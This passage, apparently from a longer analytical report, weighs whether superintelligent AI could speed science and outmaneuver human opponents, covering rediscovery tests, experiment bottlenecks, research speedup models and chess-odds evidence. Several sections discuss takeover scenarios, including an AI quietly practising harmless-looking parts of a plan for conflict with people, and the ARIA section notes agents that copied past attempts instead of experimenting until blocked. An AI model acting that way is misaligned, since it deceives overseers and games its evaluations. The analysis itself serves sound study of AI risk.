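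Zahavy thinks language models couldn't come up with the assumptions. Einstein's crucial idea in 1907 was that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration are in some sense the same thing. Zahavy argues that no pattern of errors in the data suggested this, because Newton's law worked almost perfectly and people explained the one exception with Vulcan. Einstein got the idea by imagining how falling would feel, and language models have no experience of falling. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* notes that Zahavy thinks models can do an easier kind of abduction, such as when a doctor picks the most likely disease from a known list. He expects the harder kind to require AI that can experiment inside a realistic simulated world.

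Part of this argument works against Zahavy's conclusion. He accepts that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theories of fields. He also accepts that an AI searching the literature could plausibly find such a conflict, so a program would have had something to work on besides errors in the data. And the astronomers who preferred Vulcan had felt gravity all their lives, so bodily experience isn't enough to produce Einstein's idea.

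The writer Ian Leslie concludes from Zahavy's paper that great scientists often follow convictions the data don't support, such as Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole. That belief helped Einstein develop general relativity, which he completed in 1915, but it also led him to spend most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked. Such convictions can suggest what to look for, but scientists need observations to find out which ones are right.

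### Rediscovery tests

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a test of this question in February 2026. He proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity by itself. He would count success as a sign of human-level general intelligence.

The cutoff year makes the test easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had published his idea about gravity and acceleration and his first calculation of how gravity bends light. The AI could read about the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for it, and would then only have to do the mathematical part, which he thinks it could manage. A cutoff at the start of 1907 would test whether the AI could make the jump.

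A more detailed proposal from 2026, also called the Einstein Test, would let the AI request any experiment that people could have carried out at the time, and experts would give it the results. This would test thought and observation together, which is closer to how scientists work but wouldn't show what thought can do alone.

Several people have already built models with historical cutoffs. *Can AI achieve an "Einstein-style" scientific breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes one that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. Mostly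 it failed, producing plausible period language that didn't explain how the facts fitted together.

This is weak evidence about what AI in general can do. A version of Hla's model described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.29 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020. A model that small would probably fail even if a larger one could succeed. The occasional successes are also hard to interpret. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained another version to reason about why the old physics fails in such cases, so its training had already directed it to the problems.

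Training a larger model is also difficult, because old text is scarce and modern knowledge gets into it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents can be misdated and digital copies can contain later additions. If such a model did produce general relativity, its makers would first have to check that the theory wasn't in its training data.

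### Unfamiliar laws

Researchers can avoid leaks from the past by making up the laws. Zhang describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law. They hoped it would discover the law, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each solar system.

Other software has done much better on a similar task. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything* reports that the physicists Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook, and that their program recovered all 100. The program searched for formulas and was given the right variables for each one. Mullainathan's model was trained to predict orbits, which it could do without finding the law behind them. Its failure to find that law therefore comes partly from what it was trained to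 do, not only from a lack of data.

In June 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency published a broader test of this kind. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert could use three to six fictitious instruments in each world. It proposed theories, chose experiments, ran them and revised its theories for up to 24 hours. Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert with several language models and counted each model's best result from three attempts in each world:

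| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | No more than three of five in any world | No more than three of five in any world |

These models couldn't have remembered the answers, and ordinary scientific intuition could mislead them. Scores had also risen sharply in the six months before the test, and stronger models have come out since. The web version of the ARIA report questions the common criticism that language models can't invent hypotheses that go against accepted knowledge. The report's results are a reason to doubt that criticism, though finding an unfamiliar rule may be easier than inventing a new kind of concept, as Einstein did.

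The scoring is lenient in some ways. For example, a model could guess several rules without losing points for the false ones. In early runs, some agents also looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until Rowstron and Chadha blocked access to those records.

Albert always had instruments. Nobody could have worked out the rules of these worlds by thinking alone, because Rowstron and Chadha could have chosen different ones.

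### Mathematics needs no new data

A mathematical proof follows from axioms and definitions that everyone already has, so anyone who thinks well enough can find it without collecting new data. If a much better thinker can get far more out of the same information, we should expect to see it first in mathematics.

AI made great progress there in 2026. About 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find the Millennium Prize solution that forecasters had thought so unlikely, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

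In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

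Some of this work involves new ideas as well as long calculations. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it built on ideas in the existing literature.

These results show that able people can work on a problem for decades and still miss much that a better thinker could derive from the same premises. The same is probably true in empirical science wherever the answer follows from known laws or existing measurements. For example, GraphCast and AlphaFold both found regularities in old data that people had missed.

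But a proof can't show which equations describe the world. Real water never reaches infinite speed. It consists of molecules, and the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing it at small enough scales. Physicists know about molecules from experiments, and no amount of work on the equations would have revealed them.

*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) likewise argues that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to physics. Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, is a hard case because the effects it describes should become strong only at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest particle accelerator can reach. An AI might find a consistent theory that nobody has thought of, or notice that an existing candidate theory conflicts with an old measurement. But it can't tell which of two theories is true if they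 agree on everything anyone has measured.

Most practical problems are less extreme. A chemist looking for a new drug can use known chemistry to rule out most of a million candidate molecules, and a superintelligence could presumably rule out many more. If existing data can't show whether one of the last ten candidates damages the liver, someone has to test it and wait for the result.

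## Experiments as a bottleneck on new science and technology

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Testing the vaccine and getting it approved took another eleven months. A more intelligent designer could have saved at most two days by designing faster, but a smarter organization might have saved months by finding a quicker way to test.

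When a superintelligence can't work out a fact by thinking, it has to run an experiment. How much this slows it down depends on how much of the work is waiting for results, and on how much it can shorten the wait by thinking better.

### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour spent picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but picking out the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times faster.

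In general, if a share p of the time is sped up s-fold, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 2/3 and s is 10. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster, because the hour in the store would remain. That hour is a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Designing Moderna's vaccine took about 0.6 percent of the project's time, so instant design would have sped up the project by less than 1 percent.

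The formula treats the hour in the store as fixed, but a shopper who buys food for two weeks instead of one makes half as many trips. Better planning can likewise reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose a biologist needs 20 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two weeks of thinking and four weeks of growing cells, for a total of 120 weeks. A mind that thinks instantly but runs the same experiments finishes in 80 weeks, 1.5 times faster. If it also chooses its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, it finishes in 20 weeks, six times faster than the biologist.

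### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." *Thinkism* criticizes a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold and emails laboratories orders for proteins. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly expects little to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

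Kelly argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Scientists have to get them from living things, which takes days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than living cells, but scientists still have to check them against real cells, which they can only do as fast as those cells change.

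AlphaFold can now quickly predict the shapes of most proteins, as in the scenario, but no self-assembling factories have followed. This fits Kelly's view, though AlphaFold is a specialized program, not the general mind in the scenario.

Kelly overstates the case by saying that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since old data often contain answers that people have missed. Kelly also accepts that AI could speed up discovery considerably. The criticism is a strong reason to doubt that aging could be cured within a week, but we can't use it to estimate whether a cure would take five years or fifty.

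One of Kelly's readers objects that scientists increasingly experiment on computer models of the physical world. But Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. Engineers can test a wing on a computer because they have good equations for air and metal, and a century of measurements to check them against. Biologists have no comparable equations or measurements for a whole cell.

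### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests that we ask of each task how much being smarter helps, and over what period. The essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, most of which could loosen with time:

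| Limit | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Tests in a dish that replace tests on live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have more theories than measurements to choose among them | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | In biology, precise tools such as gene editing |
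| Human institutions | Rules for clinical trials, and people's habits | A better trial system |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also points out that many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a natural defense system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

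The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s, scientists found only a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA. Experiments did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007, and researchers did not identify an essential part of the editing machinery until 2011, a year before the tool appeared. A much smarter biologist in 1990 might have guessed what the repeats were for, but would still have needed several rounds of laboratory work to build the tool. Looking only at successful discoveries also makes delay seem avoidable, because nobody has a list of the discoveries that had to wait for data.

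A field can speed up tenfold only if the steps that can't be hurried take less than a tenth of the time its research takes now. Amodei's estimate is therefore plausible only if better tools and better choices of experiment also remove most of the waiting.

Amodei describes how human institutions would limit an AI that respects the law and doesn't harm people. A hostile AI that was willing to experiment on people without their consent could skip the approval process, but it would still need somewhere to do the experiments and would have to keep them secret.

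### Ways to save on tests

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast thinker wouldn't just wait for experimental results, because thought can partly replace experiments. It could look for the answer in existing data, and they list several other methods, most of which scientists already use.

Researchers can sometimes shorten an experiment by measuring an early sign of the outcome instead of waiting for the outcome itself. When doctors tested early HIV drugs, they had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. Later they measured the amount of virus in the blood, which shows within weeks whether a drug is working. But such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. A trial that counted deaths then found that two of the drugs increased deaths compared with a placebo. Someone usually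 has to run the slow test at least once to know that a substitute is reliable.

Drug companies use robots to run rough tests of hundreds of thousands of chemicals, many at a time, on a protein or a dish of cells. They then examine the few that seem to work. Running tests together saves time, but it isn't possible when each test depends on the result of the last.

**Testing several things in one experiment.** Suppose an engineer wants to know how seven changes affect the strength of a plastic. Testing them one at a time, with four samples of each and four unchanged samples for comparison, takes 32 samples. Statisticians have long known how to do it with eight. Each sample combines several changes, in a pattern that puts each change in exactly four samples. Comparing those four with the other four gives the effect of that change as precisely as testing it separately. The method assumes that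 the changes don't alter one another's effects. If they do, the engineer needs more samples and more thought to work out what happened, though a fast mind can do that thinking quickly.

**Building faster equipment.** The Human Genome Project was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares note that its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better machines and methods. They also imagine a bacterium that an AI could instruct by radio to make one drug after another. This idea is much more speculative, and developing the bacterium would itself take many experiments.

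Yudkowsky and Soares's example of building for several possible answers is the GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, engineers fitted a test satellite in 1977 with an atomic clock and a correction that they could switch on from the ground. They watched the clock for about twenty days, saw that it ran fast by nearly the amount Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on. They still had to run the test, but the design let them launch before they had the result, which saved more time than the twenty days of waiting took.

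Building for several possible answers works best when there are few of them and none rules out the others. A satellite can carry a switch, but a patient can't safely take ten drugs in case one of them works. People invented most of these methods, so they already get part of the benefit. A superintelligence would gain an advantage only by using them better or finding new ones.

### What scientists report

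AI has sped up several stages of research, and the stages that remain slow are becoming bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) adds that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

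The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and it recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog could mean that laboratory testing is delaying discoveries, if the new hypotheses are as good as the old ones. It could also mean that AI has mainly added poor hypotheses, in which case a better AI would help by picking out the ones worth testing.

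*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) gives firmer evidence, from a randomized trial in a field with few physical experiments. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to Claude Code, its programming agent, for two months. Within six months they had started 14 percent more data-based projects than a control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Social scientists often take more than six months to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers.

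AI may also be helping more with routine work than with choosing experiments. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing account for more than half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Using AI this way speeds up each round of research but does not necessarily reduce the number of rounds.

### How far AI could speed up whole fields

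The shopping formula assumes that extra work on one step can never make up for a shortage at another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes and very high for two brands of printer paper.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts the elasticity into a model of research in which a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its tasks between people and machines. If machines become unlimitedly good at a share p of the tasks, and the elasticity σ is below 1, the model implies that progress speeds up by at most

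(1/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ))

The comparison is with machines that are only as cost-effective as people. When σ is zero, this is the limit the shopping formula gives for instant travel.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 1/3 | Limit if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

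The limit depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI can't do, and on whether better analysis can partly make up for fewer experiments. Making AI slightly better at the tasks it already does has a smaller effect. In Jones's model, if AI and other machines account for 20 percent of a laboratory's spending, making them all 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 0.2 percent.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), as summarized in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), estimates that researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If AI did everything else and research budgets stayed the same, output in those sciences would grow to an estimated three to four times its current level. The shopping formula allows only 2.5 times, but an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3 could account for the difference. The estimate for some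 computational fields is 15 to 16 times.

These results come from a model that leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials. The estimates for present-day AI are far lower, at 1.96 times for computer science and 1.41 times for chemistry, even if every scientist adopted it. The model also assumes that people keep doing the physical work. Robots that could do it well would remove that limit, but cells would still need time to grow.

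### From hypotheses to treatments

In biology, AI can already suggest hypotheses that experts take seriously. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's Co-Scientist system a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving. Within two days the system returned five explanations, and its top-ranked one matched the team's unpublished answer. Having that hypothesis early on would have saved the team years, but Penadés could recognize it as correct only because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

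Co-Scientist also helped Gary Peltz of Stanford University look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and the system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the system's three did. A random split of the five drugs would put both effective ones in the group of three 30 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the system chooses better than Peltz.

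It has been difficult to predict how cells will respond without testing them. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models could predict changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers alter one or two of its genes. Some of the models had learned from data on millions of cells, but for pairs of genes, none did better than adding together the effects of altering each gene alone.

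A likely reason is that most of the cells in the training data were unaltered. Such data show which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when someone changes one of them. Newer models may do better, especially if laboratories produce more data from altered cells, but those data would have to come from experiments.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40 percent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though few AI-discovered drugs had got that far. Chemists know a lot about what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, which AI can learn from existing data, but they know much less about which proteins cause a disease.

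One of the most advanced of these drugs in 2025 was rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. Tests in people began in 2021. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small to show that the drug works. Human testing had already taken more than twice as long as the design, and the drug still needed a larger and longer trial.

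Better predictions could still save a lot of money by reducing the number of failed experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, each trial would take as long as before, but a company would need to test an average of two drugs for each success instead of ten.

Automated laboratories can speed up the physical work of running experiments. A robot that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a technician, and a company can buy more than one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be very expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, says they can't make living cells or chemical reactions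 go faster. A hundred robots can run a hundred week-long experiments at once, but ten such experiments still take ten weeks if each depends on the result of the one before.

### Does AI research have the same problem?

In AI research, experiments are computer runs in which researchers train a model in a new way and measure how well it performs. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, chips could become the bottleneck, because each company has a limited number of them and a large training run can take months.

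In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI research speeds up from twice its present pace to a hundred times or more, even counting the time experiments take. By the shopping formula, a hundredfold speedup is possible only if the parts that don't get faster make up less than 1 percent of research time today.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, calls such a speedup very unlikely in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025). Lambert argues that the important advances come from studying data and taking expensive risks on a hunch, rather than from rapidly optimizing a narrow score. For example, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial training examples about following instructions also improved a model's mathematics, which nobody had aimed for. Lambert also doubts that companies will hand billions of dollars of scarce computing power to automated researchers.

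Human researchers don't clearly have an advantage in making lucky discoveries, though. A system that runs ten thousand small experiments will also get unexpected results, and it may be better at noticing them. If automated researchers repeatedly got better results from the same chips, companies would have a strong reason to give them more chips. Lambert's argument is more convincing for advances that show up only in very large models, where each attempt is slow and expensive.

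In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their result depends on how they measure computing power. When they count all of it alike, they find that researchers and chips are good substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress a great deal with the chips a company already has. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. When Whitfill and Wu measure computing power relative to the size of those models, they find that extra researchers can hardly make up for a shortage of chips.

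The best available estimate depends on how large it assumes a useful experiment must be. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, automated researchers can work around a shortage of chips, and they can also write programs that use each chip more efficiently. Four companies over ten years are too small a sample to settle the question, especially since none had automated researchers at the time.

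### Skills without practice data

Even unlimited computing power might not be enough for an AI to learn skills it can practice only in the outside world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in most fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's view, an AI that improved itself against tests inside a data center would excel at those tests without becoming equally good at anything else.

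AI systems have improved most at programming. A program is text, so the internet contains millions of examples of the work itself, and a computer can check the result. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Someone who had read every presidential biography would still have little practice at winning elections. Reed adds that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.

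Simulated practice has a related problem, because an AI has to know what counts as success before it can simulate a task. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular test. Markets are even harder to simulate, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist until customers decide what to buy.

*Limits to Learning* makes the same point about AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human learning about the board game Go in a few days by playing against itself. An AI can't get unlimited practice in the real world, so the essay concludes that it couldn't take over the world without first trying and conspicuously failing.

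People do many things without having practiced them. A diplomat's first negotiation with an armed group may go well because the diplomat has bargained with other people before. Reed doubts that AI skills transfer this well, and points out that companies still build practice tasks for their models one at a time. But some skills do transfer. GPT-5.5, for example, ran experiments to work out the rules of a chemistry that Rowstron and Chadha had invented.

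An AI could also start work without a skill and learn it on the job. Reed replies that researchers in a data center couldn't tell which learning method is best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on. Without those problems, they might not find the best method, but they would need only one that learns faster than people do.

An AI can gain real-world experience much faster by running many copies. If a million copies each work for one hour and pool what they learn, they gain about 114 years of experience. Many of them would learn the same lessons, and an hour is too short to learn how a five-year project turns out. But for short tasks such as sales calls, a widely used AI could soon have more practice than any person. Reed accepts that AI can become superintelligent in this way, and expects it to happen through years of use in the economy, where other people can anticipate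 it.

A plan can sometimes succeed on the first attempt if its parts have been practiced separately. Apollo 11 landed on the moon on its first try because astronauts and engineers had practiced nearly every part of the mission in simulators and on earlier flights. An AI could prepare for a conflict with people this way too, as long as the parts looked harmless. It could practice negotiating or running a company during ordinary work, but an attempt to shut down a power grid would attract attention the first time.

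## Outmaneuvering opponents

An AI that has practiced every part of a plan still has to carry it out against people who want to stop it. To succeed, it only has to do better than they do, and if events are hard to predict, they are hard for both sides to predict. This is an objection to the skeptical argument that extra intelligence would give the AI little advantage over its opponents.

Suppose two companies make a long series of separate bets on what customers will want, and nobody could get more than 55 percent of them right. One company gets 55 percent right and the other gets 52 percent. After a single bet, the better company is hardly more likely to be ahead than behind. After 100 bets it is ahead about 64 percent of the time, and after 1,000 about 91 percent. A small advantage adds up over a long contest, provided that no single loss ends the contest and the weaker company can't buy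 the same forecasts.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), expect people to be able to get forecasts from AIs, much as a company can buy them. They accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but doubt that it would beat people who use AIs that have only short-term goals.

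A goal is short-term, in their sense, if people can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are designing a bridge, writing a program that passes its tests, or choosing shares to hold for a week. Maximizing a country's output over a generation and taking over the world are long-term goals. Nobody can judge a strategy for such a goal with confidence until someone has carried it out.

Their main argument is that the skill needed to make the best possible forecast first rises, then falls, as the forecast period gets further away. A forecast for next week takes more data and computing than one for tonight. But beyond the prediction horizon, no forecast beats a rule of thumb that anyone can use, such as quoting the seasonal average.

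Barak and Edelman therefore think AI will be much more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reasoning and later check whether market share grew.

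An AI chief executive would outperform this arrangement only by finding strategies that nobody could explain so simply. A chess engine's queen sacrifice can be such a strategy, if its only justification is a huge tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman call such strategies "three-dimensional chess" and think the world is too unpredictable for them to work. They also doubt that a company's board would follow one on trust.

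An AI trying to seize power would then face people with engineers, analysts and security software as good as its own. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals could win only if it were much stronger, in several important fields, than AIs without such goals.

Another argument is that long-term goals are hard to train for, because feedback becomes rare as tasks get longer. If each step of a task has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 percent of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6 percent of hundred-step attempts do. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because developers can reward progress along the way and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks.

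### Objections to the curve

AI Impacts makes two corrections. The curve should account for how chaotic a system is as well as how many years ahead a forecast reaches. And the skill required doesn't have to fall at long range, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them can be difficult. The benefit of additional intelligence does fall, but the argument doesn't show that it falls close to zero.

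The curve also describes forecasts that nobody updates, but a chief executive can revise a plan every week. Long-range success may come from many good short-range decisions. A company that gains 1 percent on its rival every quarter is 49 percent ahead after ten years, even if neither could forecast beyond the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman could reply that short-term AI would help a human chief executive with those decisions too. This is their best point. It holds if the person has time to read the advice and act on it, but it is weaker in a conflict where the AI can act a thousand times while the person is still reading.

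They mention a precedent in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine could beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. People with the best engine are still at no disadvantage, but only if they let it choose the moves.

### Swedish test scores

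For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman turn to the entrance tests of the Swedish army, which measured the cognitive ability of men who later went into various occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
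| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman think chief executives and mayors make longer-term decisions than doctors do, yet doctors score higher on intelligence tests. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are overlooking smarter candidates, given how much companies pay their leaders.

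The scores fit other explanations equally well. Medical schools select students largely by grades, while a mayor has to win votes. AI Impacts points out that if companies have to trade off intelligence against something like charisma, chief executives will score lower than doctors even if intelligence is valuable in both jobs.

Suppose boards pick the best one man in a thousand, judging by the sum of sixteen unrelated qualities that count equally, one of which is intelligence as measured by the test. The chosen men would score on average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for large companies, even though intelligence counted as much as each of the other qualities.

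One pattern in the table also conflicts with Barak and Edelman's reading. Chief executives' average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Decisions at large companies affect more people and probably extend further into the future, so by their reasoning extra intelligence should matter less there. Larger companies may attract stronger candidates, but they apparently see some use in intelligence.

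Occupations also may not sort neatly by time horizon. A reader of the essay objects that science depends on long-term programs, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

Even perfect data on Swedish men would cover only the human range of intelligence. An advantage far beyond that range could matter much more than the differences within it, just as differences in height between adults matter little in most jobs but being ten meters tall would matter a great deal.

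### Chess without a queen

Lee's objection to the chess analogy was that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Chess players can study such unequal contests by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds, and seeing how much missing material the difference in skill can offset.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal, whose rating is roughly 1100, describes playing full-strength Stockfish at several handicaps. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal started those games with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Once all the bishops and knights are exchanged, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps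 with. When Stockfish started without a rook instead, titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play like someone rated about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably.

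Nobody had designed Stockfish or AlphaZero to play from behind, however. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, have now trained versions of it for odds games, and these versions are far stronger at such games. Earlier engines struggled against grandmasters when they started even a knight down. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), the previous best result in games of about half an hour was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon.

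Since then, Leela has played several matches against much stronger opponents. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three against Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two according to The Spectator's *Man and machine*. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who helps run the odds versions of Leela. In bullet chess each player has a minute or two for the whole game, in blitz a few minutes, and in classical chess an hour or more.

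| Leela starts without | Opponent and type of game | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, rapid, 2024 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Nakamura, blitz, 2025 | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura, blitz, 2025 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, classical, 2025 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, blitz, 2026 | Lost 14–20 |
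| A queen | Nakamura, bullet, 2025 | Drawn |

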